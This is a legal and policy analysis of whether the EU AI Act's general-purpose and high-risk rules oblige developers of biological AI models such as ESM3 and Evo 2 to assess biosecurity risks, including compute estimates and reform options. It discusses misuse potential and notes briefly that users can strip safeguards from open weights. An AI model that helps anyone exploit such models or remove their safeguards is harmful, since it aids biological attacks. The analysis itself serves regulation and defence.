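# Biosecurity duties for developers of biological AI models that general-purpose and high-risk AI rules do not cover

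## Biological AI models and the duties AI law places on developers

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein sequences, DNA or the shapes of molecules, and does biological tasks. Researchers use these models to look for medicines and vaccines and to build gene-editing tools. The same abilities could in principle help someone design a dangerous organism or toxin, so the models are a concern for biosecurity, which guards against deliberate misuse of biology (biosafety guards against accidents). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, and almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together.

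The heaviest duties in AI law fall on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and on systems with certain sensitive uses, such as border control. Many biological models appear to fall into neither group, so it is unclear whether anyone has a legal duty to find out how dangerous a given model is, let alone to reduce the danger. This section first describes what the models do, then uses the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, to illustrate the problem.

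### What the models do

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, probably the best-known biological model, predicts the shape from the string. The protein may already exist, but finding its shape without the model would take a good deal of laboratory work.

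Other models generate new sequences. ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Users enter what they know or want, such as part of a sequence or keywords for the protein's function, and the model fills in the rest (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). In one demonstration, ESM3 generated a working green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. Its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. By one estimate, natural evolution would take hundreds of millions of years to produce that much difference.

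Evo 2 does something similar with DNA. It learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from all domains of life, and it can write long new sequences. Researchers have used it and its predecessor, Evo, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them proved viable in laboratory tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the first genome-scale design by generative AI, with the caveat that these viruses do not infect people.

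Unlike ESM3, a chatbot that answers biology questions learned from text that people wrote, and it replies in words. If asked about green fluorescent protein, it will explain, more or less reliably, what biologists already know. ESM3 returns a string of amino acids or a set of coordinates instead of an explanation, and this output is of little use to anyone who doesn't know what to do next. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (August 2024), Halstead judged that novices were unlikely to get far with such tools because they lacked both scientific knowledge and programming skill.

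The difference also affects testing. Examiners can test a chatbot by asking it a bank of questions and marking the answers. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that biological models need other methods, such as computational tasks, and that nobody can currently confirm that a novel design works without making it and trying it out. Halstead adds that a chatbot test mostly checks whether the model passes on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, while a test of a biological model might create dangerous knowledge that nobody had. A legal duty to "test the model" could therefore be sensible for chatbots but unwise, if taken literally, for biological models.

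The line between biological and general-purpose models is blurring. Chan and colleagues cite work in which Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) on its own, and experiments confirmed the designs. Pannu and colleagues define biological AI models broadly, including any model "capable of meaningfully manipulating" substantial quantities of biological data, so some chatbots probably qualify now. The narrower definition, based on training data, fits the legal problem better because general-purpose AI rules already cover leading general-purpose models that are good at biology.

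### Uplift, and two ways of adding to harm

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than without it. Estimates depend heavily on the baseline, which should usually be a person with internet access because much biological knowledge is easy to find online. In a randomised uplift study, researchers set a task to people with and without the model and compare their performance. A model's uplift also varies by user, so Chan and colleagues want separate figures for each kind of user. An expert in the relevant field may gain mostly speed and breadth, while a state laboratory may gain little relative to what it can already do, but enough in absolute terms to matter.

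Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew a distinction that much of the later debate has kept. AI might raise the number of people able to cause harm, or it might raise the worst harm that anyone could cause. Sandbrink expected chatbots to do mainly the former. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had a virologist with a doctorate leading its biological weapons effort and still failed, and Sandbrink suggests that a patient AI assistant might have got such a group past some of its mistakes. Biological AI models would mainly raise the ceiling, by extending what already skilled groups can design. With no safeguards in place, Sandbrink's scheme looks like this:

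| | Without chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| **Without biological AI models** | Only a few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach the capabilities that already exist |
| **With biological AI models** | The worst possible harm rises | The worst possible harm rises, and more people can reach it |

The division isn't strict, and Sandbrink didn't present it as strict. Biological models could also lower barriers if their designs worked the first time, without laboratory testing. Filling the bottom-right cell would require only a language model that can run a biological model, not a new invention.

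The size of either effect in practice is still disputed, but the distinction already matters to anyone writing a rule. A trial with novices is a reasonable test of a chatbot, but it could find no uplift from a biological model that only specialists can run. It would not show what specialists could do with that model.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained core, and it becomes a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

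The Act puts duties on only one kind of model, the general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider does not have to charge for the model. The European Commission explains in its published FAQ on the Act that an open-source release can count as placing on the market. Developers who release open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter a model, may therefore be providers too.

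Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation ready for regulators;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which carries the text as amended up to July 2026, also exempts open-source providers from the first two duties unless their model is in the upper tier. All four duties concern paperwork and transparency, and on their face they do not require a provider to ask whether its model might help someone make a pathogen.

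Biology becomes relevant in that upper tier, the general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Both routes apply only to general-purpose models.

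Article 55 then adds four duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, has the legal wording; in plain words, the provider must:

- test the model by up-to-date methods, which includes deliberately trying to make it do harmful things, and record the results;
- work out what large-scale risks the model could create in the EU and where they come from, and reduce them;
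- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- protect the model, and the hardware it sits on, with adequate cybersecurity.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with Article 55, covers biological risks explicitly, although the article itself does not use the word "biological". The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. The first is the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, so it includes biosafety as well as biosecurity. The others are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and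 harmful manipulation. The first risk also covers both halves of Sandbrink's distinction, since it includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing their potential impact.

A signatory must identify the risks, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and start again. It must complete this cycle at least once before the model goes on the market. A provider that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

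However, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk duties. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that these providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. The AI Office has also had little time to tighten these practices. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them only a year later, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

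The rules for systems differ in that they depend mostly on use. The Act bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas such as law enforcement and education. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and the system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry only transparency duties.

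The Act classes all other AI systems as "minimal to no risk" and imposes no obligations for them. When the Act was first proposed, an estimated 85% of AI systems were expected to fall into this class. The name is a little misleading for biosecurity, because a system belongs to this class if it fits none of the others, and nobody has to assess its biological risks first.

The Act therefore contains one duty that squarely covers biological misuse of a model. That duty, in Article 55, does not apply to a model that isn't general-purpose, however hazardous the model may be.

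Other bodies of law might cover some of what AI law does not. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Export control covers dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. The proposed EU Biotech Act lists "biotechnology products of concern", which suppliers could provide only to people with a legitimate need. All three were written mainly for things other than AI models.

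### Five test cases

Who, if anyone, must assess and limit a model's biological risk probably depends on how broad the model is, how its developer releases it and how many parties are involved. Five cases illustrate the differences.

- **Case A: a large protein model offered through an API.** An API is a connection that lets customers use a model while it stays on the developer's servers. The two larger versions of ESM3, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only in this way, and EvolutionaryScale filters their use for safety. The arrangement also makes managed access possible, meaning that the developer can reserve the model, or some of its functions, for users it has checked. Here the developer plainly could limit the risk, and what needs settling is whether the law obliges it to.

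- **Case B: the small open-weight sibling of that model.** ESM3's 1.4-billion-parameter version is free to download for academic research. Qureshi and colleagues expect the larger versions to do better on harder tasks but describe the core functions as the same. Once someone has a copy, the developer can no longer filter requests, and Sandbrink notes that users can strip out any safeguards in the published weights. Any duty that is to have much effect would have to bite before release. Whether A or B counts as general-purpose at all is contested.

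- **Case C: a narrow model that predicts one trait of one pathogen family.** An example would be a model that estimates whether new variants of a virus will escape existing immunity, which is useful to know when choosing a vaccine. Such a model may be small and cheap to train, and nobody would call it general. Halstead observed that some potentially risky tools are of this kind, so a law that looks for breadth could pass over them entirely.

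- **Case D: a language-model agent that operates biological models.** The user asks in ordinary language; the agent picks a suitable biological model, runs it and explains the output. CRISPR-GPT, a system of this type for gene editing, has already helped junior researchers carry out successful experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research on how much more accessible such interfaces make biological tools. The Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so both sets of rules can apply. But three developers may be involved (of the language model, of the agent and of the biological model), and a duty on one need not reach the others.

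- **Case E: an open general-purpose model that someone else trains further on biological data.** In 2023 Sandbrink thought that language models adapted in this way could become the most powerful biological design tools of all. The original provider may have released a model with no special talent for biology. The Commission, for its part, regards the person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. It is possible, then, that the first developer assessed a model without the dangerous ability and the second, who added it, has no duty to assess anything.

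## When a biological model counts as general-purpose in the EU

Whether EvolutionaryScale has paperwork duties under Article 53 or risk duties under Article 55 for ESM3 depends first on whether the model counts as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues applied the Act to ESM3 and concluded in May 2026 that it does not appear to regulate the model meaningfully. The Commission would probably treat ESM3 that way today. But one of the numbers they relied on is wrong, and the Act's wording leaves more room for the opposite conclusion than the Commission's guidance does.

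### The definition and its recitals

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into downstream systems. It excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market. The same requirements apply however a model is released, whether through an API (case A) or as a download (case B).

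ESM3 easily meets the integration requirement, because other software can rank its output, screen it or send it to a laboratory. Researchers produced the green fluorescent protein in roughly this way.

The range of tasks is harder to judge. Qureshi and colleagues list generating new sequences, predicting structures, inverse folding (finding a sequence that folds into a given shape), labelling a protein's function and designing proteins in repeated rounds. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, by ESM3's developers (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024), adds some more unusual tasks. In one, the developers gave ESM3 the active site of the digestive enzyme trypsin and asked for a much shorter protein around it. The model cut the length from 223 amino acids to 150 and, according to structure predictions, kept the site intact.

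A biologist would probably call these different tasks, but a lawyer for the company could argue that they are all one task, completing partial descriptions of proteins. The Act has no rule for counting tasks, but the lawyer's argument is too broad, because by the same logic a chatbot has only one task, predicting the next word.

The AI Act does not define "significant generality", and its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, help only a little. Recital 97 repeats the wording of the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should be considered general and competent at a wide range of tasks. Self-supervision means that the model learns by filling in hidden parts of its data, without human labels. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 this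 way, by hiding a random share of the tokens that describe each protein and having the model predict them. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters.

Recital 98 is probably the Act's best support for counting ESM3 as general-purpose, as it mentions neither human language nor any particular subject. But recitals guide the reading of a law and cannot create duties on their own, and the phrase "a large amount of data" is vague. Recital 99 points the other way, giving large generative models as the typical example and mentioning text, audio, images and video. The list is open-ended, but Qureshi and colleagues take it as a sign that lawmakers were thinking of models with human language in them.

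Readers of the Act disagree about when a biological model counts as general-purpose. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interpreted the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI as including biological design tools. The Austrian regulator RTR says that general-purpose models "are not limited to language models" and could also include classification models. By contrast, Moulange, Nelson and Wünn wrote *Biological tools and the EU AI Act* in January 2025, before the Commission had issued any guidance. According to Qureshi and colleagues, they found that the framework does not easily accommodate large models that specialise in one domain.

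### The Commission's test

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission decided that it could not list every task a general-purpose model must perform. It wanted a test that developers could check easily, and chose one with two conditions.

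Under paragraph 17, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Paragraph 19 justifies the second condition by saying that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." Taken at face value, that statement weighs against treating a protein model as general-purpose.

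Paragraph 20 allows exceptions to this test, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while one that does not meet them is general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and handles a wide range of distinct tasks.

The guidelines also list nine examples of models that fall outside the definition. Eight of them used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. They include models that transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess, forecast the weather or write songs. Qureshi and colleagues think the chess and weather examples closely match ESM3. They also argue that since the songwriting model doesn't qualify despite using a little human language, a model that uses none plainly can't.

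The Commission's examples don't settle the main question about ESM3, which is whether its tasks are narrow. All eight excluded models were trained specifically for one kind of job, and the Commission excludes each on the condition that it can do *only* a narrow set of tasks. It excludes the songwriting model because songwriting is narrow, however much language a lyric contains. None of the nine examples is biological, and including a protein model, whether classed as general-purpose or not, would have settled most of this question.

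Practising lawyers have the same complaint about the test in general. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the classification as vague, probably on purpose, and predicts that uncertainty about what counts as general-purpose will continue.

### Which versions of ESM3 pass the compute threshold

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, correctly gives the largest version of ESM3 a training compute of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly give a figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which would put even the free download at about ten times the threshold.

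The Commission's own rule of thumb is enough to raise the alarm. For language models of the usual design, it estimates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 1.4 billion parameters and all 771 billion unique tokens in ESM3's dataset, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold. Even that is too high, because the small model saw only part of the data. The supplement to the journal version of the ESM3 paper, by Hayes et al. (2025), has the actual figures:

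| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 1.4 billion | about 80 billion | 6.72 × 10²⁰ | about 1/150 |
| Small, open weights | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | about 1/37 |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | about 1/4 |
| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | about 11 times |

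The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30% of the true value. The open model's training compute is 37 times smaller than the threshold, so no choice of accounting method will make it reach the threshold.

In case A, the large model passes the compute condition and the medium one fails it, although EvolutionaryScale offers both through the same API. The medium model was still capable enough to design the green fluorescent protein. The open model in case B fails the compute condition by a wide margin, so the human-language condition is not the only one that excludes it, contrary to what Qureshi and colleagues supposed.

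The corrected figure also weakens their argument from Recital 98. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on "a large amount of data", which the formula puts at about 17 trillion tokens. The open ESM3 was trained on about a third of one trillion. A one-billion-parameter protein model would have to be trained on the entire ESM3 dataset more than twenty times to reach the threshold. The Commission based the number on seven language models and one image generator, and text is much more plentiful than protein data. A biological model can therefore be large and varied by the standards of its field and still fall well below the threshold.

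The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The medium ESM3 would have exceeded that threshold, but the open model would not. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the smaller models it had used for reference were unrepresentative, since academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

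Some open biological models are large, however. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, so the same rule of thumb gives it around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2 and the large ESM3 both meet the compute condition, so whether they count as general-purpose depends on the language or generality condition.

### Whether a protein sequence is language

Hopkins has two arguments for treating such models as general-purpose. One works inside paragraph 17:

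1. A model meets the criterion if it used more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language.
2. The large ESM3 used about 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. The guidelines nowhere require the language to be human. The phrase "natural language" appears only in examples, and the examples are not exhaustive.
4. Protein sequences are a language, in which combinations of amino acids carry meaning much as words and sentences do.

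It follows that the large ESM3 already meets the criterion, and the AI Office need only confirm it.

Premises 1 and 2 are fine. The case for premise 3 is stronger than Hopkins makes it, because a footnote in the guidelines counts computer code as text, so the Commission's idea of language already includes more than natural language. ESM3's output is also literally text, a string of letters. ESM3 handles a few human words too, since it can both take function keywords as prompts and predict them. Qureshi and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the point when they write that ESM3 "receives no human-language input at any stage", although handling a fixed set of labels is very different from conversation.

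Premise 4 is the problem. ESM3's developers call it a language model, and Hopkins quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA on the "language of life", but in machine learning "language model" often describes how a model works, not which subjects it can handle. Paragraph 19 singles out language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason about more or less anything. Amino acids don't allow this, since nobody can use them to ask ESM3 about contract law or even about how to run an experiment.

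The chess example is also a problem for Hopkins's argument. Chess moves, too, are written as strings of symbols with strict rules about what may follow what. If any structured string were language, a chess model trained with enough compute would meet the criterion, yet the Commission plainly assumes that a chess model may generate no text at all. The footnote also counts against the argument, because the Commission added code there but not biological sequences.

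The argument therefore probably fails as a reading of the present guidelines. The Commission could still adopt Hopkins's definition in a later version, but that would rely heavily on a metaphor. It would be clearer to write "or biological sequences" and defend the choice openly.

### Whether generality within biology is enough

Hopkins's other argument accepts that "language" may mean human language and relies on paragraph 20:

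1. A model that fails the paragraph 17 criterion is still general-purpose if it exceptionally displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.
2. Generality within a single domain, such as biology, can be significant.
3. The large ESM3 communicates in protein language, stores a vast amount of biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function, which are the abilities that the Commission itself associates with generality.

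Therefore the large ESM3 is a general-purpose model, whatever one thinks about language.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and three points count against it. Paragraph 20 is for exceptions, but Hopkins wants to use it for a whole class of models. Paragraph 19's remark that no other modality compares with language suggests that the Commission would not expect many exceptions. The weather example covers models of "physical systems", a phrase that could also describe proteins.

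But several points favour counting a flexible protein-design model as general-purpose. The Act requires "significant" rather than complete generality, and neither Article 3(63) nor Recital 98 requires a model to work across domains. Under paragraph 19, image generators can be general-purpose even though they only make pictures, because flexible image generation serves many purposes. Flexible protein design also serves many purposes, such as developing medicines, industrial enzymes and laboratory tools.

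The Commission's speech transcription example may give Hopkins the most support. A transcription model works in courtrooms, hospitals and kitchens, but the Commission still calls it narrow because it does only one kind of task. ESM3 does several kinds of task within one field, so it has a fairly strong claim to being general-purpose if the kinds of task matter more than the number of fields.

Premise 3 is loosely worded, since "communicates in protein language" brings back the argument about language that this one was meant to avoid. The wording hardly matters, because the legal test is about tasks. This is the better of Hopkins's two arguments, and a court could accept it.

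Paragraph 20 sets no minimum compute, so the medium and open versions could also qualify, though the word "competently" might exclude the weaker ones. Hayes et al. tested how well the models could design proteins around given binding sites. After extra training for this task, the large model solved about 66% of the 46 sites, the medium one 37% and the small one 19%. The gap was smaller in predicting structures, where the open version scored 0.81 and the large model 0.88, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The open model is therefore competent at some tasks but poor at the hardest design work, and the Act does not specify how well a model must perform to count as competent.

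Hopkins extends the argument to narrow biological models, but much less convincingly. Hopkins argues that such models combine unusually well because one writes a sequence and another predicts its properties, so together they can do far more than either alone. That may well be right as a description of the risk. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point about chatbots and biological tools, whose interactions may create risks that "neither technology presents to the same degree in isolation."

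But the law classifies models one at a time. Article 3(63) lists suitability for downstream systems as a separate requirement from generality. If suitability were enough to prove generality, the generality requirement would be redundant. The Commission excludes a transcription model from the definition even though its output can feed into almost any other program. The narrow pathogen-trait model in case C therefore falls outside the definition on any reading that gives effect to every requirement. The biological model in case D must likewise qualify on its own.

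### Designation as a model with systemic risk

Even if the Commission accepts all this and treats the large ESM3 as general-purpose, EvolutionaryScale would have no duty to look for biological risks. The model was trained with about a ninth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so Article 53 would apply but Article 55 would not. For Article 55 to apply, the Commission would have to designate the model under Article 51(1)(b), which it can do below the compute threshold.

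A model qualifies for designation if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. These include parameters, data, compute, benchmark results and reach in the EU market. They also include the kinds of input and output a model handles, for which the annex gives biological sequences as its example. Hopkins takes this example as evidence that lawmakers had biological risks in mind, as do Qureshi and colleagues.

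Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced *general-purpose* models. If this means an all-round comparison, ESM3 can never qualify, because it can't write a letter or fix a computer program. There are two decent arguments against excluding it. Annex XIII refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, which makes sense only if regulators compare models within the same modality. And Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Compared with other biological models, the large ESM3 had a good claim to high-impact capabilities when it appeared in 2024. Its developers believed that nobody had trained a biological model with more compute, according to *ESM3*, the current version of the announcement on the website of the research organisation Biohub.

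That claim weakens with time, because the Commission says the standard will rise as the most advanced models improve. Leading general-purpose models can now design protein binders, so a biological model from 2024 may no longer match the best of them even at the tasks it was built for. Yet open weights downloaded in 2024 are still as useful for misuse as they were then. A rising standard is reasonable for identifying the most advanced models, but it is a poor test of whether an older specialist model is dangerous.

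Article 3(65) also requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Aspen Digital criticises this phrase as vague because many of the same risks also arise from older and simpler AI systems. A provider of a protein model could argue that if several narrow tools offer an attacker the same help, the risk is not specific to a general-purpose model. The counterargument would rest on Recital 110, which explicitly mentions chemical and biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development.

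These points don't rule out designation, but the opening of Article 51 does for now, because it applies only to "a general-purpose AI model". Annex XIII helps to rank models that already meet the definition in Article 3(63), but it cannot bring in models that don't. Its mention of biological sequences doesn't prove that specialised models meet the definition, because chatbots can also read and write DNA sequences. Hopkins accepts that a model must count as general-purpose before it can be designated.

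The Commission would also need evidence. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call these ratings subjective and have not tested them by measurement. A company could challenge a decision based only on such ratings. The evidence is weaker still for the open model, because EvolutionaryScale filtered viral data out of its training set. When Hayes et al. tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins, the correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.28 without the filtering and 0.17 with it, no better than a crude baseline that uses no information about the protein family. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of the systemic-risk tier. A provider would reply that removing data changes what the model can do in the first place, and the guidelines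 don't settle which view is right.

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, and a provider's duties normally begin when it learns that its model has been designated. But the Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. ESM3 dates from June 2024, so EvolutionaryScale could probably wait until then to comply.

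### Three ways to bring biological models in

Reformers have three main options: designate individual models, revise the guidelines, or amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose. The results differ from case to case, partly because of the compute figures above. The table shows two versions of the guideline revision because they would catch different models.

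| | Large ESM3 (case A) | Open ESM3 (case B) | Narrow pathogen model (case C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designation under the present rules** | Risk duties, if the Commission first accepts generality within biology | Same route, with weaker evidence | Out of reach |
| **Guidelines without the language condition** | Paperwork duties | Still below the compute threshold | Out of reach |
| **Guidelines that accept generality within a field** | Paperwork duties | Paperwork duties, less any open-source exemption | Out of reach |
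| **Amendment separating systemic risk from generality** | Risk duties once designated | Risk duties once designated | Risk duties possible |

Qureshi and colleagues call designation the easiest short-term remedy. It requires no new legal text, but it covers only one model at a time. Hopkins objects that case-by-case decisions may be uneven and that models nobody brings to the AI Office would stay unregulated. This concern is reasonable, especially since more than a thousand biological tools exist, although very few are nearly as broad as ESM3. A single well-argued designation would also show other developers how the Commission interprets "significant generality", which is currently unclear.

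Hopkins prefers clarifying guidance, while Qureshi and colleagues want both designation and new guidelines. The Commission can revise the guidelines on its own, and has promised to do so when technology or experience makes it necessary. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language condition, adding an exception to it, or introducing a test of generality within a specialised field. They present these as different forms of one remedy, but with the correct compute figures, they would not all cover the same models. Dropping the condition would cover the large ESM3 and Evo 2, but neither of the smaller versions of ESM3. A test of generality within a field could cover all of them, but it might also cover broad weather models that pose no comparable danger, unless the Commission confined it to biology.

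New guidelines alone would trigger only the paperwork duties, a more basic limit that neither proposal discusses at length. Developers would not have to test a model for misuse until the Commission also designated it as posing systemic risk. Hopkins responds to the concern about burdening science by noting that only the most powerful models would face the strict duties. That is true, but it also means the guidelines could bring every large biological model into the Act without leading to any biosecurity assessments.

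The European Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines or to have said publicly how it would classify a protein model. In May 2026 its page for the guidelines still carried only the July 2025 text. In October 2025 the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), released six outside studies on how to identify and classify general-purpose models. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a report by the centre's own researchers (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), then surveyed 480 biological AI systems and described the results as relevant to implementing the AI Act. The report thanks staff in the department that houses the AI Office for feedback, but carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The AI Office has also hired outside experts on chemical and biological risk. According to the announcement,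 *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, they will work on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that could include ESM3 only if it were first classified as general-purpose, which has not happened.

Qureshi and colleagues propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. They consider this robust but slow, because it needs new legislation. It would also take more drafting than they suggest, because three other provisions would have to change. Article 3(64) measures capabilities against general-purpose models, Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to them, and Article 55 places its duties on their providers.

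Even then, most of the Annex XIII criteria measure size, breadth or popularity, so a small model that does one dangerous thing very well would score poorly on nearly all of them. To cover case C in practice, lawmakers would have to add a criterion for the harm a model's specific abilities could cause.

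## High-risk rules, exemptions and altered models

A developer whose biological model is not covered by the general-purpose rules could still have safety duties if the model were part of a high-risk AI system. This rarely happens, because the high-risk rules depend mainly on what a provider says its system is for, and no provider markets a system for making pathogens.

### Why biological design is not a high-risk use

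Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use case in Annex III.

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition excludes misuse, even when it is foreseeable. A protein model's appeal to a terrorist therefore doesn't affect whether a system built on it is high-risk.

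To deal with evasive providers, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule those uses out. But this helps only with uses that Annex III already lists.

Once a system is in the high-risk tier, Article 9 requires its provider to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oddly, this duty covers software that sorts job applications but usually not software that designs proteins.

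The Annex I products closest to biology are medical devices, including tests on patient samples, so software that diagnoses a disease from a patient's DNA could be high-risk. Medicines are not in Annex I, so a model that helps to design a drug is not a component of a listed product. A safety component is one that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or one that endangers them by failing or malfunctioning. A protein model that designs a toxin on request does not meet this definition, because it is not meant to reduce risks and has not malfunctioned. AI that screens DNA orders for danger has a safety purpose, but it would be high-risk only inside an Annex I product that needs outside assessment.

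The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Biometrics covers recognising and categorising people by their bodies or behaviour, not designing biological material. A system must also match a specific use case within an area, so a biological model would not automatically be high-risk even if the police used it.

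The Commission can add use cases to Annex III without new legislation, but only if they meet both conditions in *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The system's intended use must be in one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the systems already in the annex. In judging the risk, the Commission considers how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it would be reversible. A model that could help to cause an epidemic would meet the risk condition more easily than most software now in the annex. The Commission still couldn't add it, because biological design is not in any of the eight areas.

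The European Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amendment to add a ninth area. Article 112 requires the Commission to report to them by August 2028 on whether the annex needs new areas.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but added nothing on biology. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the changes final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July.

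It mainly delayed the high-risk rules, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems put on the market before their rules apply will mostly stay outside them unless their design changes significantly. A DNA-based diagnostic system that goes on sale in early 2028 might therefore never have to comply.

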